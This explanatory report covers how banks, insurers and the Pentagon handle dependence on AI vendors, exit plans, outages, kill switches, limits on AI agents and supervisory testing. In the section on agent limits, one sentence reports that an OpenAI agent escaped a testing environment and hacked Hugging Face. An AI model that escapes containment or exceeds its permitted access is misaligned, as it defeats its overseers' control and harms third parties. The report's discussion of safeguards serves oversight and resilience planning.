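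The Pentagon's task was harder because it had to disconnect Claude from each piece of software separately, and any replacement needed security approval. Swapping the models themselves was simple, according to a source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude on its secure networks, who spoke to Scientific American. Staff also had to learn a new set of errors. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Some of a reviewer's expertise in when to doubt an output is therefore specific to one vendor's model, and an institution loses it when it changes models, even if nobody resigns.

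*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said on 10 September that the Pentagon had moved its work on Maven, a military data platform, off Anthropic months earlier and would finish moving the rest by the end of the month. The article also quotes Michael as admitting that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported the end of the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's tools in early October. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's story, attributes the delay past the original August target to the number of systems that contained Claude.

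How well the replacements work is less clear. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. But he had a stake in the switch looking successful, and users' preferences don't show whether they now catch more or fewer errors.

The courts ruled too late to spare anyone the move away from Claude. The California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but it ruled exactly six months after the president's order. It also accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own vendor. The Washington court considered a different law and ruled two to one for the Pentagon, which let it keep removing Claude (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the Civil Rights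 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. An institution in the agencies' position has to start leaving its vendor before it knows whether the order to leave is legal.

The order also reached companies that had no part in the dispute. The defence secretary announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. If the announcement was taken literally, a bank could have lost its document software just because the software company also sold to the Pentagon. Government lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By then, a cautious supplier might already have switched models.

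### What a vendor can do to a model it has delivered

The Pentagon had justified its decision partly by the fear that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not do this. Once the Pentagon or its contractors had installed a model, Anthropic could not access it, change it, shut it down or see what users typed. To update Claude, Anthropic had to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before approving.

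In 2025, by contrast, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service. The vendor's control depended on how each agency had deployed Claude, and most banks are closer to the CDC's position.

A fixed copy protects a customer from changes to that copy, but not from what the vendor builds into the next one. In the Washington case, the majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform some national security tasks. A customer that keeps the old copy to avoid this risk will gradually fall behind institutions with newer models.

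### Why two vendors can fail together

The Pentagon responded by using several vendors. This protects well against a dispute with one vendor, a price rise or a retired model, but less well against outages, because vendors may depend on the same cloud provider.

Suppose each of two vendors is down 1 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01 percent of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001), or about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose half of each vendor's downtime comes from a cloud they share. Both fail whenever that cloud fails, which is 0.5 percent of the time. Their other failures rarely coincide, so they add little to the total.

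| Share of each vendor's downtime caused by the shared cloud | Both vendors down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9.5 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 44 |
| All | 1.00% | 88 |

With one vendor, the bank would lose its AI for 88 hours a year. Adding a second vendor would cut this to less than an hour if the two vendors' outages were independent, but only by half if they shared half their downtime. Even a 10 percent overlap would make joint failures about ten times as common as they would be if the outages were independent.

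On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted services around the world for about 15 hours. It affected the AI search company Perplexity and customers of several British banks, including Lloyds and Halifax. A bank whose AI and ordinary systems depend on the same cloud provider may lose the AI and some of those systems at the same time, just when its staff need the systems to work without the AI.

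Different vendors can rely on the same foundation model as well as the same cloud. If two companies' document-reading products use the same model, both will fail if its developer has an outage, and both may misread the same payslip. A second vendor may also lack spare capacity if thousands of other customers switch to it at once. The FSB draft advises firms to record their AI suppliers and those suppliers' own suppliers, and suggests asking vendors how they have tested their ability to cope with severe shortages of hardware or energy. The bank could start by asking both software companies which model and cloud region they use, and requiring notice if either changes.

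### Contract rights

The FSB draft's practice on third parties calls for contract terms that let a firm monitor the service, obtain information, audit the vendor, access its data and end the arrangement. Firms can share the cost of an audit with the vendor's other customers. Some large banks also reassess vendor AI periodically and require vendors to notify them of changes. If a vendor won't disclose enough, the draft suggests testing the product more before launch, using it first for low-risk tasks, and having people oversee it more closely. It also says a firm may have to reject the product.

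These rights are worth having, but each has limits. Thirty days' notice of a new model helps little if validation takes four months. An auditor can check how a vendor handles data and releases updates, but still can't explain why a large model produced a particular summary. An indemnity may repay the bank's losses long after the outage, but it doesn't help the bank process applications in the meantime. A small bank may be unable to negotiate any of these terms with a large AI company, especially if it deals with that company only through another supplier.

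### Exit plans under EU law

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires them to have an exit strategy for any digital service that supports a critical or important function. A firm must be able to leave the service without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its service to clients. It must document its exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and describe how the firm would move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house.

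Article 30 sets out what the contract must contain. For critical or important functions, this includes rights of inspection and audit, notice of developments that could materially affect the service, and a transition period during which the vendor keeps providing the service while the firm switches away.

A bank could comply with DORA and still be unprepared. DORA requires an exit plan only when a tool supports a critical or important function, and a tool's importance can grow unnoticed. When the bank buys software to summarize documents, officers still read every file, so losing the summaries would be a nuisance. Two years later, they may rely on the summaries and no longer have time to read the files. If nobody has reconsidered the tool's classification, the bank won't have an exit plan for it.

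The transition period also binds only the vendor, so it gives no protection against a government order, and a bankrupt vendor may be unable to honour it. A plan that assumes 12 months of cooperation would not have helped an agency that lost Claude in a day. The Pentagon missed its deadline even though Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the move. A bank therefore needs one plan for an orderly change of vendor and another, which may include manual operation, for the first few days after a sudden loss.

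### Models and tests the bank keeps itself

The bank could download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights so that others can run it. Nobody else can then change or retire the bank's copy, and it will keep working if the developer closes. In an emergency, even a model slower and less capable than the best commercial one would keep part of the service going if it could summarise the 60 files a day that go to officers.

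The bank needs chips, engineers and security work to run the model. If it rents the chips from the cloud company that its main vendor uses, the bank's copy and the vendor's service can still fail together. Downloading the weights doesn't make the model less opaque. The FSB draft notes that some models described as open source have licences that restrict their use, so the bank's lawyers need to read the terms before an emergency.

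A test set is much cheaper to keep. The bank could choose 500 old applications, have experienced officers write down what a correct summary must mention, and store everything in a format that any model can read. When the vendor announces a new version, validators can run the set on it overnight. If the old version missed 10 gaps in income and the new one misses 40, the bank will know before its officers start relying on the new version. The bank can also use the same 500 files to compare possible replacements, so it needs less time to leave the vendor. The Pentagon tested new versions of Claude similarly, by comparing their answers with those of earlier models and of people.

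The test set depends on retained expertise. If officers can no longer tell what a good summary should contain, they can't write the answers, and the bank may be tempted to use the current model's summaries instead. The bank would then reject a better model for not repeating the old one's mistakes. The set also needs new cases as applicants and fraud change. Even with a good test set, a bank that changes vendors may have to leave behind a model that the old vendor adapted with the bank's data.

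### The case for relying on vendors

For many institutions, a vendor is the safer choice. The FSB draft warns that advanced AI can find more software weaknesses, and find them faster, so firms may have to install security fixes more quickly. A large vendor can assign hundreds of engineers to this work, while a small bank may have six people running all its systems. An in-house service can also be less reliable. If it is down 3 percent of the time, the bank loses 263 hours a year, three times as many as with a vendor that is down 1 percent.

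Vendors' products may also be much more capable. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, and the official blamed both the restricted environment and missing features such as AI agents and access to email. An institution that runs everything itself may give up much useful work to avoid a vendor failure that never happens.

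An institution that builds a model in-house may still not understand it. If the two employees who developed a bank's scoring model both resign, the bank has an opaque system and no vendor to ask for help.

These are strong arguments for buying AI, but they don't justify being unable to leave the vendor. The bank can rent the best model available and still keep its own data, its test set and a few officers who can judge a summary. How much more it should spend on preparing to leave depends on the tool. An elaborate exit plan for software that suggests meeting times would cost more than the disruption of losing it, since staff can email each other instead, but a bank that loses the only software that can read its loan files may have to stop lending.

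## How a service continues when its AI is switched off

An institution may also switch off its AI deliberately, because the system has started to make bad decisions. The institution then needs another way to keep the service running, and people can rarely do all the work by hand. A team of 100 reviewers that loses its AI for five days can need another two weeks to catch up. Hospitals that lost their computers to a cyberattack admitted fewer patients. In card-fraud screening, people are too slow to take over at all.

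### Who stops the system, and when

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, an institution must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The institution must still decide who makes that decision and which warning signs should prompt it. A sensible arrangement lets many people pause the system but only a few restart it. Pausing lending for an hour without good reason leaves a bank with an hour's backlog, whereas restarting a faulty model too early leads to more bad decisions after the bank has been warned. Michigan's automatic fraud findings, for example, continued for nearly two years despite employees' doubts.

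Managers should set the criterion for stopping the model in advance, because a manager who can foresee a backlog will find reasons to wait. Suppose a bank employee checks 200 automatic decisions a day and normally finds four wrong. The bank could pause the model on any day with 12 or more errors, which chance alone would produce less than once in 1,000 days. But if the usual number of errors doubled to eight, the count would reach 12 on only about one day in ten. A weekly total would show the change more reliably, rising from about 28 errors to 56.

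A firm can respond to some bad results without shutting the model down. Under the FSB draft, a firm with mild concerns tests the model more and monitors it more closely, while one that finds poor results may update, redevelop or retire it. A firm can also restrict the model to lower-risk uses until the concern passes.

Some bankers doubt that their institutions could carry out a shutdown well. In an individual response to the FSB's consultation, Stephen T cites a 2026 Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US banking professionals. About 34 percent named kill-switch procedures as the AI risk for which their institution was least prepared. They were comparing their own institution's weaknesses, so the figure doesn't show how many banks lack such procedures. Stephen T asks for a limit on the time between the decision to stop and full deactivation, and for regular drills.

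Staff also need to know what to do with work in progress. When the bank stops its credit model, applications without a score can go straight to the fallback. If an application has a score but no decision, officers should discard the score and start again. Decisions that applicants have already received are harder to handle. The bank has to estimate when the fault began, recheck every decision since then and ask its lawyers which approvals it must honour. If the fault began three days earlier and the bank receives 2,000 applications a day, it has 6,000 decisions to recheck just as it loses the model.

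### Limits on AI agents

A wrong credit score does no harm until someone acts on it, but an AI agent acts by itself. According to the FSB draft, an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and can make a mistake at any of them. As firms use more agents, it becomes impractical for people to watch every decision as it happens, and an agent's actions may be difficult or impossible to undo.

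Spending limits work even when nobody is watching. Suppose an agent pays refunds to a bank's customers, one every two seconds, and a fault makes it pay people who are owed nothing. If staff take ten minutes to notice and stop it, it makes 300 payments. With a limit of 200 euros per refund, the bank could lose 60,000 euros. Adding a limit of 5,000 euros in any 60 minutes would cap the loss at 5,000. A limit on the total also prevents an agent from avoiding an approval threshold of 1,000 euros by splitting a payment of 9,000 into ten of 900.

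The FSB draft mentions approval by two people as an option for large payments. It also suggests denying agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to make the payment.

The FSB's October 2026 report calls for approval triggers, and one good basis for them is whether anyone can undo the action. An agent needs no approval to draft a letter closing a customer's account, because an employee can delete the draft, but a person should approve sending it. If an action is irreversible but not urgent, the bank can delay it, for example by holding each refund for an hour so that staff can cancel it.

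Triggers for human approval also have to be selective. If a bank's agent completes 10,000 tasks a day and 2 percent of them need a five-minute approval, the approvals take about 17 hours a day, slightly more than two people can do. If 20 percent need approval, the bank needs about 22 people. If it assigns only two, they will approve tasks without reading them.

An agent might exceed the limits set for it. Reuters reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. Telling an agent not to exceed a limit is therefore a weak safeguard, and the bank should also enforce the limit in its payment system. The FSB draft recommends several layers of defence, so that if one fails, the others still work. It also recommends giving each agent, and any agents it starts, only the access they need for their tasks.

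### Reducing an agent's autonomy in stages

The FSB draft uses "kill switch" for measures ranging from complete shutdown to a gradual handover of work from the system to people. *The Mills Review*, a report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority on AI in retail finance, sets out an "autonomy spectrum" of five roles that offers a way to think about the stages in between. The law firm TLT summarises the roles in *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. At one end of the spectrum, people use AI as a tool. Further along, the AI compares options and makes recommendations, and at the far end people mainly set boundaries, grant permissions and oversee results.

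The review expects firms to give AI more autonomy gradually, but a bank could take the same steps in reverse. If the refund agent starts making mistakes, the bank could lower its limit from 200 euros to 50, then require approval for every refund, then let the agent only suggest refunds, and finally switch it off. The FSB draft advises firms to define what would trigger a change in the form of oversight, such as a fall in measured performance. Each stage gives staff more work, so the bank has to know how many approvals they can handle. If an attacker may have taken control of the agent, the bank should shut it down immediately.

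Fully shutting down an AI agent involves more than closing its program, because the agent may hold passwords and open sessions in several systems and may have started other agents that have their own. In Stephen T's view, an agent whose access tokens still work has not been deactivated.

A shutdown can also interrupt a task halfway. If the agent has taken money from one account but not yet credited another, someone has to complete the transfer or reverse it. If staff simply restart the agent, it may take the money again. The bank can prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference and having the payment system reject repeats. The FSB draft recommends recording an agent's key intermediate steps, and staff could also use such a log to see where each task stopped.

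### Fallback options

The options below run from the one that preserves most of the service to the one that preserves least.

| Fallback | What the institution must have ready | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the model | A stored copy, or a vendor that still offers it, and software that accepts it | May have the same fault |
| Second model | A tested connection and cut-offs set for that model | May share data, a cloud provider or a foundation model with the first |
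| Simple rules | Written criteria that staff have tried on past cases | Treats unusual applicants badly |
| Manual work on urgent cases | Practised staff, access to records and a definition of "urgent" | Most cases wait |
| Suspension of the service | Messages to customers and a contact for people in hardship | Everyone goes without |

An institution should sometimes skip the first options in the table. If a credit bureau is sending a bank the wrong files, both the earlier version and the second model will produce wrong scores, so the bank should go straight to assessing applications by hand, using documents from the applicants.

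The FSB draft notes that returning to an earlier version can be difficult or impossible with some AI. The vendor may have retired the version, or the fault may lie outside the model. For example, the draft describes attackers inserting malicious data into the information store an agent draws on. If the bank restores last month's model but keeps the corrupted store, the agent may behave just as badly, so the bank also needs a copy of the store from before the attack.

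A backup model needs its own cut-offs. If the new model puts an applicant's risk at 7 percent and the old scorecard puts it at 10, a bank that switches to the scorecard without changing its cut-offs will refuse people it would have approved a day earlier. A bank that already runs the old scorecard for comparison, like the retail lender in the FSB draft, can work out the right cut-offs from recent cases.

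Simple rules can handle the easy cases. The bank might approve loans below 2,000 euros for existing customers who have never missed a payment, decline applicants who are in default on another loan, and leave the rest to loan officers. The bank needs to test these rules on past applications before using them, since a rule that looks cautious may approve many bad loans.

### Clearing the backlog

Suppose an insurer has 100 claims reviewers. Each handles 50 cases a day with AI and 12 without it, and 4,000 cases arrive daily. With AI, the team can handle 5,000 cases a day, but without it only 1,200. The calculation has two steps:

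backlog = days without AI × (daily arrivals − daily capacity without AI)

days to clear it = backlog ÷ (daily capacity with AI − daily arrivals)

During an outage, the backlog grows by 2,800 cases a day and reaches 14,000 after five days. When the AI returns, the team can clear only 1,000 old cases a day, because it has to spend the rest of its time on new ones. Clearing the backlog therefore takes 14 more days. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

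| Situation | Backlog after five days | Further days to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 14,000 | 14 |
| Reviewers handle only 8 cases a day without AI | 16,000 | 16 |
| 4,500 cases arrive daily | 16,500 | 33 |
| The insurer has 80 reviewers | 15,200 | Never |
| Simple rules settle 60% of cases during the outage | 2,000 | 2 |

With 80 reviewers using AI, the insurer can handle exactly the 4,000 cases that arrive each day. The team has no spare time to clear a backlog, so without overtime or extra staff the insurer would stay 15,200 cases behind.

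If reviewers lose a third of their unaided speed, their recovery takes only two days longer, but the loss matters much more for urgent cases. If 1,000 of each day's cases are urgent, reviewers who each handle 12 cases a day can finish all of them, while reviewers who each handle 8 leave 200 waiting every day.

If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, the longest wait is 3.5 days, for a case that arrives halfway through the second day. An insurer that promises an answer within three days would therefore break its promise in any outage longer than about 4.3 days. If reviewers deal with urgent cases first, the other claimants wait longer.

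The sum is optimistic because it assumes reviewers never wait for each other. *Simulating the overload of medical processes due to system failures* models a hospital in more detail. The researchers first send simulated patients through the hospital one at a time, so each has every resource available. They then use realistic arrival times and disable a system such as medical imaging, so patients compete for the remaining resources. An insurer could have a similar bottleneck if all 100 reviewers need advice from the same two doctors.

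### Hospitals that lost their computers

Cyberattacks on hospitals provide some of the best measurements of what happens when an institution suddenly loses its usual systems. Many involve ransomware, malicious software that blocks access to data until the victim pays. According to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*, nearly 75 percent of the ransomware attacks on US hospitals from 2016 to 2021 affected patient care. Hospitals diverted ambulances, lost their electronic systems and delayed scheduled treatment.

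In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 80 hospitals in England's National Health Service, which led to cancelled operations and delayed cancer care (*Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*). *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared that week with a normal baseline. Infected hospitals admitted about 6 percent fewer patients a day overall and 4 percent fewer emergency patients. Total activity across all hospital trusts did not change significantly.

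The 6 percent fall in admissions is small compared with the insurer's loss of three quarters of its capacity. One likely reason is that doctors could still examine and treat patients, since the computers had never done that work. Admissions also don't measure how long patients waited or how well staff treated them.

The evidence on deaths from WannaCry is mixed. Ghafur and colleagues found no increase, though they considered mortality a crude measure of harm. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a study of a different question, found that hospitals affected by WannaCry scored about 7 points higher on a standardised mortality index for 2017. The link is statistically strong, but a disruption lasting days seems unlikely to have raised a whole year's index that much. The affected hospitals may have had other problems, such as old equipment.

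A cyberattack on one hospital may also harm patients at hospitals nearby. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, describes a study by Pham and colleagues of hospitals close to one that was under attack. Among people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent. The lower figure could represent one survivor among 22 patients, in which case a few different outcomes would change it greatly. Still, diverted patients plausibly overloaded the neighbouring hospitals, and the review finds that patients with strokes, sepsis and heart attacks also face greater risk when treatment is late.

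These figures can't predict the harm from losing AI alone. A hospital under cyberattack may lose its records as well, which leaves it worse off than one that has only switched off a diagnostic model. But the doctors in these studies were still used to making diagnoses themselves. After ten years of relying on AI, doctors might cope less well even with every record available.

*When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) describes a major cyberattack on an Israeli general hospital. An attack like that also cuts off any emergency procedures and contact lists that an institution keeps only on its own network. If many institutions lose the same AI at once, they can't send their patients or customers to each other.

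### When people are too slow to take over

A bank cannot train staff to take over card payment checks by hand, because it has only a second or so to accept or refuse each payment. Suppose it receives 2 million payments a day. Even if people could check each one in ten seconds, the bank would need about 740 of them, and they would be guessing while customers waited at the till.

The bank still has choices. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and the average fraud is 150 euros, so that criminals attempt to take 300,000 euros a day. The options might compare as follows:

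| Option | Fraud losses per day | Genuine payments blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model, which stops 80% of fraud | €60,000 | 10,000 |
| Simple rules, which stop 50% | €150,000 | 40,000 |
| No screening | €300,000 | None |
| Refusing all payments | None | 1,998,000 |

Using rules instead of the model for three days would cost the bank 270,000 euros more in fraud, but that is probably better than leaving nearly 2 million customers a day unable to pay. With the rules, the bank would also need about 267 people to answer the phones instead of 67, assuming every customer with a blocked payment calls and each call takes three minutes.

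In a service this fast, people can't decide each payment without AI, but they can decide the rules for handling them. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a case study in which an AI agent proposes card-fraud rules and staff approve each one before it takes effect. If the agent writes all the rules, though, the staff may lose the ability to write one themselves. A bank that also wants a fallback for the agent should have analysts who can write a rule, estimate which payments it will block and decide how much fraud to tolerate.

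Whether a second automated system is enough depends on the purpose of the duty. If the purpose is continuity, a second system can meet it if the two are unlikely to fail together. If the purpose is accountability, the bank also needs someone who understands the second system well enough to answer for its decisions, which is easier with 50 written rules than with another opaque model. However, criminals can test fixed rules with small payments and learn to avoid them, so a second model may be better in a long outage. If the purpose is to protect individual customers, neither rules nor a second model is enough, because a traveller whose only card has stopped working needs to reach an employee who can unblock it.

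If the second system fails too, the bank would have minutes to choose between accepting payments without screening and refusing them all. It could also limit payments to small amounts, say up to 50 euros, but only if it has already worked out the limit and authorised someone on duty to apply it.

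## How supervisors test whether these abilities exist

Financial supervisors rely mostly on documents, interviews and records to check whether a bank could lend without its model. They can read the bank's plan for doing so in an afternoon, but watching the bank carry it out takes days and costs the bank money. The written evidence and interviews can show that a bank has no fallback, but rarely that its staff could use one. Aviation and nuclear regulators are stricter and require pilots and reactor operators to pass regular simulator examinations.

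### Seven tests, from weakest to strongest

| Test | What the supervisor requests | What a pass shows | How an institution can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading policies | Oversight rules, names of responsible staff, fallback and exit plans | Someone has thought about the problem | Buy a template from a consultant |
| Interviewing staff | Conversations with reviewers and managers | These people can describe the work | Choose and coach the interviewees |
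| Reviewing past cases | A random sample of complete files | The recorded reasons support the decisions | Write the reasons afterwards |
| Analysing override logs | Every output, final decision, reviewer and time taken | Reviewers sometimes disagree with the AI | Set a quota of harmless overrides |
| Seeded-error test | Reviewers' decisions on files with planted errors | Reviewers catch errors of that kind | Plant obvious errors or warn the staff |
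| Exercise with the AI switched off | Figures on speed and quality without the system | Staff can do that much work unaided | Pick a quiet day and bring in extra people |
| Rehearsed vendor exit | A real transfer of some work to the alternative | The institution can move that work | Move the easiest product with the vendor's help |

A supervisor learns more when a bank fails a document review than when it passes. A missing fallback plan is a weakness the supervisor can find without running an exercise, but even after reading an excellent plan, the supervisor still knows little about the bank's staff. It therefore makes sense to start with the documents and save more demanding tests for banks whose documents look good.

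The best test also depends on the ability being tested. Seeded errors give the best evidence that officers can doubt and override a score, but they don't show whether the bank could handle 2,000 applications a day without the model. A bank could change vendors smoothly even if its officers accept everything the new model produces.

### Policies, interviews and past cases

A supervisor can learn more from a policy by checking its details. If the shutdown procedure names a manager who left last year, nobody has used it recently. The supervisor can call on a Sunday the emergency number listed in the plan, or ask when the bank last revised the document and how many versions of the model it has installed since then.

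The supervisor should choose interviewees from the staff list on the day, because otherwise the bank will send its best speakers. She should ask each officer for the last score the officer disagreed with and open that file with them, since asking whether they review scores carefully is useless. Interviews are still weak evidence of skill, because people who have lost a skill may be as confident as before.

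Past cases show what staff did when no supervisor was watching. The examiner should read each file and reach a decision before looking at the bank's. The sample also has to be large enough, because if an examiner finds no badly reasoned decisions in 60 random files, as many as 5 percent of the bank's decisions could still be badly reasoned. Michigan's review of its automated fraud findings was a test of this kind. It clearly exposed the errors, but only after the agency had accused tens of thousands of people.

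File reviews are becoming less reliable because a language model can write a convincing reason for any decision in seconds. An examiner who finds 40 well-written explanations can't tell from them whether the officer did the reasoning. The examiner could ask the officer to explain a decision without the notes, or check whether the officer wrote the reason before or after the decision.

### What a low override rate means

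Suppose the officers at two banks each review 1,000 outputs, and both groups override 1 percent of them:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong outputs that officers corrected | 8 | 8 |
| Correct outputs that officers reversed | 2 | 2 |
| **Overrides in the log** | **10** | **10** |
| Wrong outputs that officers accepted | 2 | 72 |

Suppose Bank A has a good model and alert officers, while Bank B has a poor model and officers who approve nearly every recommendation. Their logs look the same, and a supervisor who checked all ten overrides at each bank would find eight correct. Overrides also correct more decisions than they spoil at both banks, so the benefit condition doesn't distinguish the banks either. The banks differ in the model errors that officers accepted, which a log doesn't mark as errors. Loan outcomes would eventually expose some of these errors,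 but not the wrongful refusals.

A log can still provide clues. If officers accept outputs after a median of 20 seconds, and opening the applicant's documents takes 40, they are not reading the documents. If the bank assigns files at random and one officer overrides 6 percent while a colleague overrides none, at least one of them is probably doing the job badly. A log is most useful when it covers a period in which the model is known to have been faulty. If a vendor's update caused the model to misread payslips for two weeks and the override rate didn't change, the officers missed the error.

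The FSB draft would have firms investigate staff who approve everything an AI agent does, as well as staff whose overrides suggest that the agent is pursuing the wrong aims. Supervisors should be careful about turning this advice into a target. If a bank's managers learn that examiners dislike override rates below 2 percent, they can tell loan officers to change 20 of every 1,000 files. Officers could comply by reducing a few loans by 50 euros.

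### How seeded errors separate the two banks

In a seeded-error test, the bank invents applicants based on old files for which experienced staff have agreed on the right answer. It gives some of these files a wrong score and mixes them into the day's real work. The officers don't know which files are invented, and the software prevents any payment on them. If the bank plants 30 errors, Bank A's officers, who catch 80 percent of errors, should find about 24, and Bank B's officers, who catch 10 percent, should find about three.

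The test also needs files whose scores look odd but are correct, such as a low risk score for someone with an unusual job. Otherwise, an officer could get full marks by rejecting every score that surprises her.

Thirty errors are enough to tell Bank A from Bank B, but not to measure either bank's detection rate precisely. If officers catch 24 of the 30, the observed rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 61 to 92 percent. A team whose true rate is 61 percent would catch 24 or more in only about one test in 40, and a team whose true rate is 92 percent would catch 24 or fewer about as rarely.

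| Errors caught | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 61% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 240 of 300 | 80% | 75% to 84% |

A supervisor should therefore hesitate to set a pass mark. If the mark were 24 out of 30, a team with a true rate of 80 percent would fail about four times in ten by chance, and a team with a true rate of 65 percent would pass about 6 percent of the time. The bank also cannot use the same 30 errors to rank its four officers, because each would see only seven or eight. For an officer who catches six of eight, the interval runs from 35 to 97 percent.

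Planting more errors would narrow the interval, but it would also change what the test measures. In an experiment published in 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. If a bank puts 30 errors into one day's 60 referred files, its officers will soon notice and become unusually alert. At one planted error per 100 files, the test resembles ordinary work, but planting 30 errors takes 50 working days and planting 100 takes about eight months.

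The choice of errors matters just as much. If a bank plants only obvious ones, such as an income with an extra zero, its officers will seem better at catching mistakes than they are. The supervisor could supply the errors itself, or require the bank to draw them from mistakes the model has really made. Neither approach covers mistakes nobody has found yet, so a high catch rate shows only that officers can recognise kinds of error that are already known.

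Airports have used this method for years. Software called threat image projection inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reacts. The screener then learns at once that the image was false, so the test is also practice. Banks could copy this method, which would give loan officers the quick feedback their work otherwise lacks.

### Switching off the AI and rehearsing an exit

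Suppose a supervisor arrives at the lending bank and asks it to work without the model for three and a half hours. The bank's plan assumes that an officer needs half an hour per file, so four officers should decide 28 files. If they need 45 minutes per file, they will finish about 18, and the plan's assumption is wrong. Hundreds of applications will arrive in the same period, so the exercise also tests whether the bank's simple rules work and whether anyone knows which cases are urgent.

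Speed is easy to measure, but the supervisor also has to know whether the officers' decisions were good. The bank can keep the model running out of the officers' sight and compare its answers with theirs afterwards. When they disagree, a panel of experienced lenders can decide the case without knowing which answer was the model's.

An institution can make a morning's exercise without AI easy without breaking any rule. It can schedule the exercise for a slow week, staff it with its best people and leave the hard files until the afternoon. It may also switch off the credit model but leave on the language model that summarises documents, which by now may do half of the analysis. Supervisors can prevent most of this by giving short notice. But one morning doesn't show how tired staff will be on the fourth day of an outage, and a supervisor can't reasonably stop a bank's lending for a week to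 find out.

To rehearse leaving a vendor, the bank could send 5 percent of its applications, or 100 a day, through the alternative system for two weeks. It would learn how long the system takes to connect and how many outputs officers have to correct. It should check the quality of the results as well as whether the system runs, because the State Department's chatbot kept running after it changed models but lost a year of recent data. If the old vendor's engineers help with every step, the rehearsal does not test whether the bank could leave without their cooperation.

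EU law already requires financial firms to test their exit plans for critical services, although a discussion around a table may count as a test. Such a discussion can reveal missing contracts and names, but not how long officers take to learn what mistakes a new model makes.

### What supervisors do now

The most detailed guide for supervisors is the *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets*, published on 25 May 2026 by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose roughly 130 members oversee almost all of the world's capital markets. Its use is optional for members. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, the toolkit has three layers: areas that may deserve a supervisor's attention; questions to put to firms on governance, vendors, disclosure and record-keeping; and suggested indicators of how widely firms use AI, with ways to collect them.

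Kris Nathanail, IOSCO's director for standards development, explained the questions in *IOSCO launch AI supervisory toolkit* (2026), an episode of the podcast IA talks AI. Supervisors can use these questions when they visit firms, and the toolkit lists sources they can check to see whether a firm's answers match what it does. Nathanail said supervisors would still expect a firm to show that humans are involved and that it has a way to shut the AI down.

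The interviewer noted that firms can rely for now on people who remember how the work used to be done, and asked what happens if the AI breaks down after those people have gone. Nathanail answered that the toolkit puts heavy emphasis on governance, records and monitoring, so that even after staff leave, "you should always be able to come back and understand what's happened". A new employee can learn from such records why the firm chose a model and who approved it, but not how to process claims without it. Explanations didn't preserve the Finnish accountants' expertise either, although their software had a help function that explained every step.

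According to ipushpull's *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, the toolkit describes four levels of human oversight, from a person who decides everything to an AI that acts without anyone reviewing it in real time. Supervisors should work out for themselves which level applies. Ipushpull sells software for controlling AI, so it has an interest in making the requirement sound demanding, but the idea is useful. If a firm reports that a person approves every step, but its log shows approvals four seconds apart, the true level is lower than reported.

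Nathanail said the indicators are meant more to help supervisors follow AI across markets over time than to oversee the firm they are visiting. The Financial Stability Board's 2025 monitoring report has a similar set of indicators, which A-Team Insight says includes the number and type of AI applications, the share that comes from outside suppliers, and signs of innovation such as patents and recruitment. Recruitment figures would show that a bank was hiring AI engineers, but not that it had stopped training loan officers. Supervisors could also track how many staff at each firm decided a complete case without AI in the past year.

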